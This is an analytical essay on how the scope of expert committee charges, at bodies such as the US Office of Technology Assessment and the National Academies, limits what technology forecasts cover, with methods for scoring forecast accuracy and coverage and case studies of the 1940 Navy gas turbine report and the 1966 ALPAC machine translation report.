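# How the Scope of Expert Committee Forecasts Limits What They Foresee

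## Who sets a panel's question, and how

Technology assessment is the study, usually for a government, of a technology's likely effects and possible responses to them. Governments often give this work to expert committees. Each committee starts from a written question, called its charge, which sets some or all of the following: which uses of the technology to consider, which part of the economy or government to examine, and how many years to look ahead.

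A committee can answer its charge and still leave out something important. In the late 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed nuclear power, was considering a reactor on the Connecticut River. *Problems and Pitfalls*, the National Academies' chapter of a 1969 report to Congress, describes how New Hampshire, Vermont and Massachusetts tried to give the Commission's licensing board evidence that heated water from the plant would harm the river. The board refused to admit it, saying the Commission had no jurisdiction over heat, and a federal appeals court agreed "with regret". Even a correct assessment of radiation would have left out the harm the three states feared.

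The record only partly supports one explanation for poor technology forecasts, which is that expert panels are accurate about what they study and miss what lies outside it. Some panels were wrong about the very use they studied, and some with broad charges missed as much as those with narrow ones. If the explanation is right, whoever writes the charge largely decides what a government will foresee, and the panels now assessing artificial intelligence have the same problem. Testing it requires knowing which uses, sector, places, years and kinds of effect each study covered, and whether the charge or the panel itself set those limits.

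### Where technology assessment came from

The idea's main advocate in the United States was Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on science, research and development. He wanted Congress to learn about the side effects of new technologies early enough to act. At his request, the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government, appointed a panel of seventeen led by Harvey Brooks of Harvard University. The panel delivered its report, *Technology: Processes of Assessment and Choice*, in July 1969.

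The panel found that most assessments came from those who hoped to exploit the technology. In a few fields, a government agency could block a new technology, but it asked only narrow questions. According to the National Academies' chapter *Existing Processes of Assessment and Decision*, the Food and Drug Administration considered only whether a new drug was safe and effective under the described conditions of use, and the Atomic Energy Commission considered only radiation and explosions. Nobody was responsible for examining these terms of reference.

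The panel did not think wider terms would be enough. Its members thought that even an open-minded assessment could ask the wrong questions, because people find it hard to imagine scale. In 1895 the United States had four petrol-driven cars. Anyone could have predicted then that such a car would pollute the air more than a steam or electric one, but it would have been much harder to predict that there would be some 80 million cars and that they would be the chief source of urban air pollution.

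The panel first planned to learn from past forecasts but gave up. Brooks explained in a covering letter that technologies and their effects were too varied for any reasonable number of cases to represent them. The panel added that nobody could choose a representative set without already knowing how assessment ought to work. This warning applies to the best-known failed forecasts, which are well known partly because they failed.

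As a remedy, the National Academies' *Approaches and Recommendations* proposed a neutral body that could study and recommend but not approve or forbid. The panel wanted the part attached to Congress to be free to start studies on its own initiative.

Congress gave the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) a very broad remit. The Technology Assessment Act, which President Nixon signed on 13 October 1972, created the office to give "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, including physical, biological, economic, social and political effects.

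The original bill for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave four seats on its governing board to members of the public whom the president would appoint. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected that the president would then run the office, and the House replaced the outsiders with members of Congress. In the final law, the Technology Assessment Board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, plus OTA's director, who had no vote. In a 1995 article that OTA reprinted in *The OTA Legacy*, the historian Gregory Kunkle concluded that Congress wanted technical advice independent of the White House more than it wanted early warning.

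OTA's early years support Kunkle's account. The agency had an advisory council of outside experts, but the board approved OTA's first study, on generic drugs, without waiting for the council to meet. Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the board, wanted the study to settle a dispute before his own health subcommittee. OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, listed the subjects that the office itself thought urgent. Kunkle's encyclopedia entry, *Office of Technology Assessment*, reports that board members resented this bid for autonomy and that Peterson lasted barely a year. The next director, John Gibbons, sent congressional committees an annual survey of their needs and stayed for well over a decade.

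OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Congress then stopped funding it, and the office closed on 29 September 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* points out that Congress never repealed the law that created the office. Since 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has done some technology assessments instead.

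### How an OTA study got its scope

OTA's own account of its procedure, together with a 1994 talk by Peter Blair, one of its assistant directors, gives the following sequence.

1. OTA staff talked informally with members and staff of a congressional committee.
2. The committee's chair made a formal request. The board and the director could also start studies, but most requests came from a chair together with the committee's senior minority member.
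3. OTA staff checked whether the office had the resources, whether it could say anything useful, and whether interest was broad and bipartisan. Requests outran capacity, so directors consulted other committees about priorities. Blair said that a great deal of effort went into defining the scope at this stage.
4. The director sent a proposal to the board, which decided whether the study would go ahead.
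5. OTA appointed an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times. Panel members could suggest other approaches and help to refine the scope.
6. Staff wrote the draft, reviewers inside and outside the office criticised it (sometimes as many as a hundred of them), and the board authorised its release.

The outside experts therefore joined a study after a committee of Congress had chosen the subject and the board had approved the plan. They could adjust the question but seldom replace it. Blair and Kunkle agree on this but disagree about how it affected the work. Blair thought OTA's mandate had grown broader and more attentive to real problems, even though the committees decided almost everything the office did. Kunkle thought the studies fell far short of the wide-ranging monitoring that Daddario had imagined. Both can be right, because the office as a whole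 studied subjects from weapons proliferation to biological pest control, while each study served the needs of the committee that had asked for it.

### How a National Academies study gets its scope

The National Academy of Sciences now works with the academies of engineering and medicine as the National Academies, which call a panel's charge its statement of task. Federal agencies pay for most of their studies. Before a committee is chosen, the Academies' staff and board members agree with the sponsor on the study's questions, duration and cost. *Our Study Process*, a National Academies guide from the 2010s, says the resulting statement "defines and bounds the scope of the study". The statement must be approved by a senior governing committee, which often changes the text and occasionally turns a study down.

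Sponsors take part in the same negotiation. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which placed more than 200 orders with the Academies under a contract that began in 1994, had to settle the scope, approach, deliverables and cost of each order before signing it. After signing, a sponsor cannot direct the committee or suggest changes to the report.

Staff then look for committee members whose expertise fits the statement of task. The members serve without pay, gather evidence in public, deliberate in private and try to agree on a text. Members who disagree may publish a dissent. Independent reviewers whose names the committee does not know then read the draft alongside the statement of task. One or two other experts judge whether the committee has answered the reviewers' comments.

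The review of a committee's report discourages the committee from exceeding its charge. The National Academies currently tell reviewers that a report should respond to all of the statement of task "but not go beyond it or the committee's expertise". Their guide from the 2010s and their recent policy statement, *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, contain the same rule. The InterAcademy Council, an international body of science academies, also asks its reviewers whether a panel has gone beyond its charge.

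The rule is sensible because staff chose the members for one task, and their agreement on other matters carries no special weight. Reviewers must check that a report admits gaps in the evidence, and the criteria do not stop a committee from listing what it did not study. But a committee that comes to think the important effect lies elsewhere cannot simply study that effect instead. Under the current policy, a substantive change to a project needs internal approval and the consent of every sponsor.

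Outsiders cannot easily tell how much material committees cut because of the rule, since review comments stay confidential and reviewers delete the draft. A rule found in recent documents also cannot explain what committees left out decades earlier, when their instructions may have differed.

### Three choices, and what makes them narrow

Three parts of scope matter most for forecasts.

The use chosen for a study determines which applications of a technology the panel considers. For example, an Academy committee that reported to the US Navy in 1940 studied the gas turbine as an engine for ships.

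Choosing a sector confines a study to one industry, agency or field of life, a limit called the sector boundary. OTA's 1982 report on electronic mail, for example, dealt with how the technology would affect the US Postal Service.

The choice of years sets a study's time horizon, the last year it covers. *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology*, a 2017 National Academies report, examined products likely to appear over the following five to ten years.

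The Food and Drug Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture requested the biotechnology study and set its time horizon as part of their question. The statement of task required the committee to describe each agency's authority over biotechnology products, so the agencies' legal powers framed the work. It also excluded human drugs and medical devices, "per a sponsor's request", according to the National Academies' project description. The committee therefore worked within limits it had been given, but it could still decide which products to discuss and how much attention each deserved.

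The sponsor's legal remit is probably the strongest pressure towards a narrow question. An agency wants answers it can use, and it can use only those that fall within its powers. The 1969 panel described a case in which the US Army refused some Florida landowners a permit to dredge and fill part of a bay, because conservation agencies had warned of harm to fish and wildlife. A federal court ordered the Army to issue the permit, since the law allowed a refusal only for interference with navigation. The Academies' rules add to this pressure. Their policy is to take on work for which some sponsor or decision maker can act on the advice, and their reviewers check that each recommendation falls within the recipient's powers. Harvey Brooks wrote more generally in *The Assessment of Technology* (1970) that decision makers often lack the incentive, responsibility or authority to consider harm to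 sectors other than their own.

Funding is a subtler influence. The 1969 panel warned that when a mission agency finances an assessment, as agencies ordinarily did for National Research Council committees, the agency's mission may influence the result. The Council was the Academy's own operating arm, so the panel was criticising its parent. Budgets also limit scope directly. A typical OTA assessment took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000 before overheads, and from the mid-1980s Congress capped the office at 143 staff. When senators complained in 1979 about cost overruns on OTA contracts, the office replied that most came from changes to the scope of the work after it had begun.

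The task determines which experts serve on a committee, and reviewers then expect them to stay within their expertise, which narrows the study. A committee of specialists in one field is less likely to include someone who would notice an effect in another. The Academies try to mix disciplines, but they choose the mix to suit the task.

Politics shortens a panel's time horizon. The 1969 panel doubted that the American political system could deal with speculative, distant problems, and it feared that a body designed to look far ahead would lose its connection to actual policy. A panel that wants readers in government therefore has reason to limit itself to the next few years.

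The evidence from these two institutions suggests that the need for consensus is the weakest of these pressures. Seventeen people will probably agree more easily on a small question than on a large one, and many members of Brooks's panel expected their subject to be too broad for any worthwhile agreement. Yet they reached a common position on the general argument and set out their differences over how to organise the new body. OTA never asked its advisory panels to agree. Blair's reason was that Congress would probably not have needed the study if a consensus had been available. OTA's questions still followed the concerns of the committees that sent them.

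## How to score a forecast that leaves things out

A panel can fail in two ways. It can forecast something that never happens, or it can say nothing about something that does. The claim that panels are accurate about what they study and miss what lies outside it involves both kinds of failure, so testing it takes two scores:

- In-scope accuracy is the share of a panel's own forecasts that came true.
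- Coverage is the share of the effects that later proved important which the panel had named at all.

To measure accuracy, an evaluator needs the panel's report and a way to check each forecast. Measuring coverage also requires a list, from another source, of the effects that turned out to matter.

Comparing a panel's report with later events gives four possible outcomes:

- In a correct forecast, the panel said that something would happen by a certain time, and it did.
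- In a wrong forecast, the panel said so and it did not happen, or happened at the wrong time.
- An omission is an important effect that the panel neither forecast nor mentioned.
- A stated exclusion is a matter that the panel named and said it would not study.

A panel gets credit for an effect only if it named that effect, but it doesn't need to have got the date or size right. A stated exclusion earns no credit, though it is more useful than an unstated omission because readers then know to look elsewhere. For example, the 2017 biotechnology committee's exclusion of human drugs would not raise its coverage, because the exclusion did not name any effect of new drugs.

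In an invented example, a government asks a panel what delivery drones will do to the postal service over ten years. The panel makes 20 forecasts and 15 come true, so its in-scope accuracy is 75%. Ten years later, judges list 12 important effects of the drones. The panel had named 3 of them, so its coverage is 25%. Of the other nine effects, two concern military drones, which the panel had said it would not study, and the remaining seven are omissions.

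Accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. If the invented panel had dropped its five failed forecasts before publishing, its accuracy would have been 100%, but its coverage would not have improved. If it had ranged more widely, it might have made 40 forecasts, got 20 right and named 9 of the 12 effects, which would have lowered its accuracy to 50% and raised its coverage to 75%. A government that fears surprises might well prefer this broader report despite its lower accuracy.

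A conditional projection calculates what follows if given assumptions hold, so it needs to be scored separately. Suppose a panel calculates that a country will need 100 new power stations if demand for electricity grows by 7% a year. If demand grows by 2% and the country builds 20, the panel has not made a wrong forecast, because it never said that demand would grow by 7%. To test the calculation, an evaluator has to put in the real growth rate and check whether the answer is close to 20. The evaluator can also criticize the choice of 7%, but only if the panel presented it as likely.

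### What happened to old forecasts

Published scores for old technology forecasts range from 14% to nearly 90%. Much of the spread comes from different rules about when a forecast counts as having come true.

The strictest rule comes from work for the US Defense Department, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. Analysts at the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, collected forecasts from government, industry and academic documents and looked for evidence that each predicted event had happened. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), they verified 310 forecasts in a first round and 1,055 in another in 2012. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the forecasting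 method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Expert opinion was best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. A forecast counted as a success only if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

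One member of the team later applied the same rule to long-term forecasts on a wider range of subjects, including population and the economy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 well-known documents and could verify 435. Of these, 152 (35%) succeeded. Forecasts more than 20 years ahead did as well as ten-year ones, whereas in the earlier work longer-range forecasts did much worse.

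Expert opinion, the forecasting method closest to what committees do, succeeded in 10 of the 58 cases in Mullins's statistical test, or 17%, while a random guess would have succeeded 21% of the time. Mullins nevertheless concluded that every method beat a random guess. The test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show that is not evidence that the method was better. Nearly all of the expert forecasts also came from a single 1964 report by RAND, an American research institute, so they provide little evidence about expert panels in general.

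Mullins also scored forecasts drawn from scenarios by the same rule as predictions, and they made up 133 of the 435. Some of these were probably conditional projections. The sources included the 1990 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose figures for future warming depend on assumed emissions. Mullins counted 4 of its 15 verified forecasts as successes. (The printed success rate is 6.7%, but 4 out of 15 is 27%.)

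Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, used a much looser rule and got much higher scores. They took five works from 1991 to 2000 that described warfare in about 2020, including a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They drew 81 statements from these works, such as that a tank munition would be laser-guided. Ten senior Army scientists each chose the statements within their expertise and rated them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if any technologically developed country had a fully tested system, if someone was selling it, or if a military was using it, even experimentally.

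The average rating was 0.76, and 81% of the statements scored at least 0.5. Kott and Perconti also reported that 89% of the statements pointed to a promising direction for research, which a forecast can do without coming true. Statements about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection.

How Kott and Perconti prepared the statements probably matters as much as how they rated them. The original writers often hedged, saying that a technology might be possible by 2020 if some line of research went well. Kott and Perconti replaced such statements with an assertion that the technology would be available. This treats a conditional statement as a prediction and could make a careful writer look wiser or more foolish than the original text justified.

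The best-known list of technology forecasts shows how much the scoring rule matters. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the year 2000. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) had eight judges rate each one on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% had an average rating in the top two grades. The best-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business, and the worst-rated included human hibernation for months at a time. Forecasts in computing and communications were about 80% correct, compared with less than about 50% in the other fields. Mullins applied the 30% rule to forecasts from the same book and counted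 12 successes out of 32, or 38%.

It is debatable whether Kahn and Wiener were predicting at all. They wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but also that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes the second statement to mean that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to arrive, which would make them hugely overconfident. This seems the better reading, since they listed 25 less likely possibilities separately.

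Japan's government has the longest record of checking its own forecasts. Since 1971 it has run a national survey about every five years using the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. The early surveys looked 30 years ahead and grew from 644 topics in the first to 1,149 in the fifth. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that expert panels later judged about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys to have come true wholly or partly.

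Much of that figure comes from topics that only partly came true. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports how topics had turned out about 20 years after each survey. For the first survey, 28% of topics had fully come true and 36% partly. For the fifth, the figures were 10% and 58%. The institute points out that later surveys had more topics about how widely people would adopt a technology, and that judges find these topics hard to settle and often mark them as partly true.

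The Japanese judges also didn't compare each topic's predicted year with the actual year, which Yokoo explains was sometimes too hard to determine. A network that experts expected in 1980 but that arrived in 2000 would count as a success in Japan and a failure under the 30% rule.

The most recent check covered 1,596 topics, mainly from the sixth and seventh surveys. Researchers first searched press releases and news reports, then sent the unclear cases to a network of experts and settled the rest at meetings in each field. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) again found that about 70% of the topics had come true, wholly or partly.

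### Why omissions never lower these scores

All these researchers started with statements that forecasters had made and checked how they turned out. A technology that no forecaster mentioned never entered the sample, so missing it did not lower the measured accuracy. The 14% and 89% figures therefore measure in-scope accuracy, not coverage.

Kott and Perconti's study left out "false negatives", meaning technologies that arrived without a forecast, and they called this perhaps a far more profound limitation than any other in the study. They thought failing to forecast a technology was just as serious as forecasting it wrongly, because an army that does not expect a weapon may first meet it in an enemy's hands. Yokoo also concedes that the Japanese surveys may have missed important technologies. The Delphi method makes this more likely, since the published result reflects the middle of expert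 opinion and can leave out the views of a far-sighted minority.

The researchers also could not score many forecasts that people did make. The Tauri Group extracted 2,279 in its larger round and verified fewer than half. Mullins verified 57% of the usable forecasts. The researchers excluded vague forecasts at the start and dropped others for which they found no good evidence either way. The remaining forecasts are the easiest to check, and nobody knows whether they were also the most likely to come true.

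In *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a National Academies committee that studied forecasting for the military and intelligence agencies wrote that accuracy was desirable but not necessarily required for success. It also considered coverage, and faulted one existing forecasting system because its topics tended to be well-understood technologies, with too little attention to "wild cards or second-order effects".

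Some recent work counts omissions by fixing the full set of candidates before scoring, so that the evaluator can see which successes a forecaster passed over. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) required statistical models to give every capability on a list a probability of advancing in each year from 2005 to 2023, a total of 2,393 predictions per model. A model lost marks for giving a low probability to an advance that then happened. Adding 20 indicators about products on the market to four about each capability's past record made the rankings worse in most years.

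*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) describes a similar method for medical research. A forecaster picks 20 topics a year from a fixed set of candidates. A topic succeeds if, three years later, it appears in at least 100 papers a year and in at least three times as many as in the year before the list. Because the candidates are fixed, Gracia could calculate that random picks would yield about 27 successes out of 120 and perfect picks 114. Gracia's software got 85, but Gracia developed it with the outcomes already known. The real test will be six lists sealed in advance, with results due in 2029 and 2030.

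Gracia also describes a study by Khanbayov and Kurban that reports both kinds of score. They fixed their criteria using data from 2017–2021 and tested them on 2023–2025. Of the research topics they flagged, 27% took off, and those made up 63% of all the topics that did. This is roughly the reverse of the invented drone panel's result, with many false alarms and fewer surprises.

Gracia found no public programme that publishes verdicts on its own past lists, but Japan's has done so since the 1990s. The Japanese checks, however, have no fixed set of candidates. Such a set is easy to build for research topics because databases already count the papers. No database lists in advance the effects a technology might have on family life, cities or the law, so a fixed set cannot replace human judges for those effects.

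### Who writes the list of important effects

If people write the list, they will already know what happened. Someone who has read the panel's report can fill the list with things the panel missed or things it got right, depending on whether they want to criticize or defend it. Importance is also a matter of opinion, and opinions change. On this view, coverage depends more on the list-maker's attitude to the panel than on the panel's foresight.

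The best reply is to have judges who have not seen the forecast draw up the list of important effects. They need to know the history of the technology, and they should agree beforehand on what makes an effect important. Other people then compare the list with the panel's report. The judges need hindsight to know what mattered, but they cannot shape the list to suit or embarrass the panel. This is harder to arrange for a famous report, because most experts on the technology will have read it or heard about its mistakes.

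Judges who haven't seen the forecast must still decide how finely to divide the effects. If the judges in the invented example had merged their 12 effects into 8 and the panel had still named 3, its coverage would have been 38%, compared with 15% if they had split them into 20. Gracia had the same problem on a smaller scale, since the software's 85 successes covered only 59 distinct topics because some appeared in several years or under several names. A coverage figure therefore means little without the list used to calculate it. When comparing two panels on the same technology, scoring both against one list is safer than comparing percentages from different lists.

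The scorer must also decide when a panel has named an effect. Japan's 1971 survey asked about a worldwide network for booking transport and hotels, which experts expected by 1980, and about direct access to databanks overseas. None of the first five surveys used the word "internet". Yokoo counts the internet as an idea the surveys had already introduced, which seems fair for online booking. But it would be generous to credit the 1971 experts with foreseeing everything else the internet did. The fairest rule is to match each effect separately, so that a panel can get credit for online booking but not for, say, social media.

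Even with a fair list, low coverage doesn't show that a panel should have known better. Smog from cars would count as an omission for an 1895 panel, though hardly anyone then could have imagined how many cars there would be. Other evidence is needed to tell whether a panel missed something because its question was narrow, because it relied on the kind of outdated assumptions that the political scientist William Ascher studied, or because nobody could have foreseen it.

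## Choosing which use of a technology to assess

A sponsor usually asks a panel about the use it has in mind for a technology, not about the technology as a whole. Two Academy committees answered such questions, one in a 1940 report on gas turbines for ships and the other in a 1966 report on machine translation for government agencies. Both are now famous for their pessimism about technologies that went on to succeed.

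Two separate faults can lead to this. A panel can answer a narrow question that leaves out the uses that later matter most. The panel or its readers can also apply the narrow answer to uses the panel never studied.

### The Navy's question about ships

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas expand through a bladed wheel. The wheel drives the compressor, and in an industrial machine it also turns a shaft that does useful work. During the 1930s Swiss firms developed gas turbines for power stations and locomotives, and in 1938 Warren Noble, a US Navy reserve officer, reported on them to the Navy's engineers. Two naval officers, Simpson and Sawyer (1950), wrote in *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion* that Noble was so enthusiastic that the Navy almost immediately asked the Academy whether gas turbines could drive its ships.

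After almost two years of study, a National Academy of Sciences committee submitted *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940) to the Secretary of the Navy on 10 June. The committee recommended that the Navy build a gas turbine that could run continuously at 1,500°F (about 815°C) and test it exhaustively in a laboratory.

In December 1940 the Navy ordered a 3,500-horsepower laboratory gas turbine from the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers, and by 1943 it had six projects. Progress was slow. Simpson and Sawyer admitted in 1950 that ships already had good engines, so a gas turbine had to be clearly better to win funding. They also admitted that the light turbines used in aircraft lasted only about 500 hours.

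Simpson and Sawyer still thought events had shown the programme to be wise. They had in mind a warship that would cruise on steam and keep light gas turbines for bursts of speed, since wartime records showed that destroyers used the top 70% of their power for less than 1% of their operating lives. They were describing their own service's programme, so they were not neutral, but nothing in their account suggests that the committee gave the Navy bad advice about ships.

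People instead remember the committee for its passing remark that gas turbines were hardly feasible for aeroplanes, because they would weigh too much for the power they produced.

Large industrial gas turbines of the day were too heavy for aircraft but would have saved weight in ships. *The Northrop Turbodyne (XT37)* (McCutcheon, 2023) reports that they weighed about 13 pounds per horsepower, which put US Army planners off using them in aircraft. The best air-cooled piston engines weighed roughly 1.25 pounds per horsepower, judging from a comparison that the aircraft builder Jack Northrop made in 1940. A destroyer's steam machinery, however, weighed 16 pounds per horsepower, according to Simpson and Sawyer.

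### Why the weight argument did not fit a jet

The argument assumed that an aircraft turbine, like an industrial one, would turn a shaft, in this case to drive a propeller. The turbine would have to power its own compressor and still have plenty of power left for the propeller. Engineers of the time thought compressors and turbines were too inefficient for that unless the machine was very large.

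Frank Whittle, a young officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, wanted to do without the propeller. The turbine in his design took only enough energy from the hot gas to drive the compressor. The remaining energy pushed the gas out through a nozzle in a fast jet, which drove the aircraft forward.

In 1935 M. L. Bramson, a consulting engineer, checked Whittle's calculations for possible investors. The Engineering Case Library's *This Must Be Done!* reprints Bramson's report with Bramson's 1968 comments. The calculations were for a small aircraft flying at 69,000 feet, where the fuel added 628 units of heat to each pound of air. The turbine used 219 units to drive the compressor, and another 250 accelerated the jet. Capturing those 250 units to drive a propeller would have required extra turbine capacity, gears and the propeller itself, and would have caused further losses. Bramson recalled losing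 all scepticism on realising that jet propulsion was the first use of a turbine that needed the energy in the exhaust instead of in the shaft.

Flight also helped the engine in ways that a ship could not. Whittle saw that the cold air at high altitude would make the engine more efficient, and that the aircraft's forward speed would squeeze the air before it reached the compressor (NASA, 2023).

Pounds per horsepower is also a poor measure of a jet engine because the same engine has more horsepower the faster it flies. Its horsepower is its thrust multiplied by the aircraft's speed. The engine in Britain's first jet aircraft weighed 623 pounds and gave 850 pounds of thrust, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982). The aircraft reached 334 miles per hour at 5,000 feet. If the engine kept its full thrust at that speed, it produced about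 760 horsepower and weighed about 0.8 pounds per horsepower.

The difference between jet and shaft turbines explains only part of the committee's mistake, because light shaft turbines also proved possible. In August 1940, two months after the committee reported, Northrop offered the Navy a gas turbine to drive a propeller. McCutcheon reports that Northrop expected it to weigh about 2,500 pounds and produce 2,000 horsepower, and guaranteed at least 1,500 horsepower from no more than 3,000 pounds. The engine took far longer than Northrop hoped, but it ran with a propeller in December 1944. By 1950 Simpson and Sawyer were planning on 2 pounds per horsepower or less for ship turbines adapted from aircraft engines. Industrial turbines were a poor guide to the weight of aircraft turbines because nobody had needed to make them light.

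The remark counts as a wrong forecast, so it lowers the committee's accuracy even though it concerned something outside the charge.

### What the committee could have known

The first jet aircraft, the German Heinkel 178, flew more than nine months before the committee reported. The main events in the development of the jet engine were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1923 | Edgar Buckingham of the US National Bureau of Standards concludes that jet propulsion for aircraft is impractical |
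| January 1930 | Whittle applies for a patent in Britain |
| March and April 1937 | Hans von Ohain in Germany, then Whittle in Britain, run their first engines on the ground |
| 27 August 1939 | The Heinkel 178 flies with von Ohain's engine |
| 10 June 1940 | The Academy committee reports to the US Navy |
| September 1940 | A British envoy tells US officials that Britain is working seriously on jets, but gives no details |
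| April 1941 | General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army Air Corps, learns of Whittle's engine on a visit to England |
| 15 May 1941 | Whittle's engine flies |
| 2 October 1942 | The first American jet flies with a copy of Whittle's engine |
| July 1944 | British squadrons start to receive jet fighters |

The committee could hardly have known about the Heinkel, because Germany kept it secret. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a chapter from a history of the Langley laboratory in Virginia, reports that even Langley's engineers did not hear of it until 1944. Langley was part of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government's aviation research body and the forerunner of NASA.

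Langley's engineers, however, were already reconsidering jets without any news from Europe. Buckingham had assumed speeds of no more than 250 miles per hour and turbines as heavy as industrial ones. In January 1939 the Langley engineer Eastman Jacobs had a colleague rework the problem for aircraft flying at 500 miles per hour. On 11 April 1940, two months before the Academy committee reported, six members of the Langley staff agreed that jet propulsion might give high power with little machinery. They had not thought of using a turbine, and planned to drive the compressor with an ordinary piston engine. Good American engineers could therefore see that Buckingham's conclusion was out of date, but they did not yet know what would replace it.

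The Navy had another clue in March 1940, when Northrop and the engineer Vladimir Pavlecka showed its Bureau of Aeronautics a drawing of a gas turbine, apparently a pure jet. According to McCutcheon, an officer objected that the engine would burn the wooden decks of aircraft carriers, and told Pavlecka to add a gear case and come back.

In the committee's defence, its view was common. Whittle (1945) recalled hearing that the practical difficulties of a gas turbine were too great, and finding no firm to back the idea in 1930. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that when Pavlecka proposed a jet engine in the mid-1930s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney thought it would not work and would be useless if it did.

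The remark probably did little harm. NASA treats Buckingham's 1923 report as typical of what experts already believed. The Bureau of Aeronautics had asked Northrop for an informal proposal by August 1940, and in June 1941 the Army and Navy jointly paid for work on the engine.

A broader question would not necessarily have produced a better answer. In 1941, after alarming reports from Europe, NACA set up a special committee to investigate every aspect of jet propulsion. Its organisers excluded the makers of piston engines, who had an interest in the existing technology. According to NASA, members first decided that the most important problem was jet-assisted takeoff. When they later turned to turbines, their specialist panel considered only the axial compressor, a complicated type familiar to the steam turbine makers on the committee. Whittle and von Ohain had both started with the simpler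 centrifugal type. British secrecy was partly to blame, since most members could not see the details of Whittle's engine. Axial compressors did prevail in the long run, but the committee, despite its broad charge, made a poor start on the question that mattered during the war.

### Machine translation for government readers

Some 25 years later, another Academy committee narrowed the wide charge it was given. In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation asked the Academy for advice on behalf of the Foundation, the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency, all of which had paid for research on machine translation for about a decade. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee's charge covered research and development "in the general field of mechanical translation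 of foreign languages".

The committee's report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), gives two possible reasons for the agencies to pay for such research. It might be good science relevant to their missions, or it might soon make their work cheaper or better. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly been paying for the practical benefit, so it studied whether government needed machine translation.

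They found little need. They roughly estimated that federal agencies spent $13 million a year on translation from all languages. About 500 translators were registered as looking for work in Washington, and the employment office there had no requests for a full-time one. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent work to part-time translators, had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee concluded that translators were already handling all the Soviet literature for which there was obvious demand. It added that scientists could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less.

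Machine translations were also poor. The committee printed samples from four systems, and one of them had "maritime piglets" for "guinea pigs". In a test using Russian physics papers, people who read unedited machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people who read a human translation, and understood 29% less. When a human editor had corrected the output, readers were still 3% less accurate and 11% slower, and understood 13% less.

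To compare costs, the committee imagined an agency whose analysts needed 11 million words of Russian a year:

| Method | Yearly cost | Committee's view of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | $440,000 | Good |
| Machine output corrected by editors | $400,000 | Fair |
| Outside contractors | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| Staff translators with computer-made glossaries | $310,000 | Excellent |
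| Joint Publications Research Service | $240,000 | Fair |
| Unedited machine output | More than $80,000 | Unsatisfactory |
| Analysts who read Russian | No translation cost | Not rated |

Unedited output looked much the cheapest, but these figures left out the time that readers lost over it. The committee therefore calculated the saving per 1,000 words as

S = C<sub>H</sub> − C<sub>M</sub> − W × N × (T<sub>M</sub> − T<sub>H</sub>)

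Here C<sub>H</sub> and C<sub>M</sub> are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly pay, N is the number of readers, and T<sub>M</sub> and T<sub>H</sub> are the hours each reader needs for the machine and human versions. The committee used $21.60 and $7.63 for the two costs, $10 an hour for pay, and 0.16 and 0.08 hours for the reading times. The saving is then S = 13.97 − 0.80N, so machine translation saved money only with 17 or fewer readers. One agency made 175 copies of most of its translations, which would mean a loss of about $126 per 1,000 words if each copy had one reader.

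The calculation rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that machine output took twice as long to read, as it did in an experiment by committee member John Carroll, a psychologist. The physics test found readers only 21% slower, which would put the break-even point between 65 and 85 readers. The second is that every copy had a reader, although the committee itself suspected that agencies were paying for translations that nobody read.

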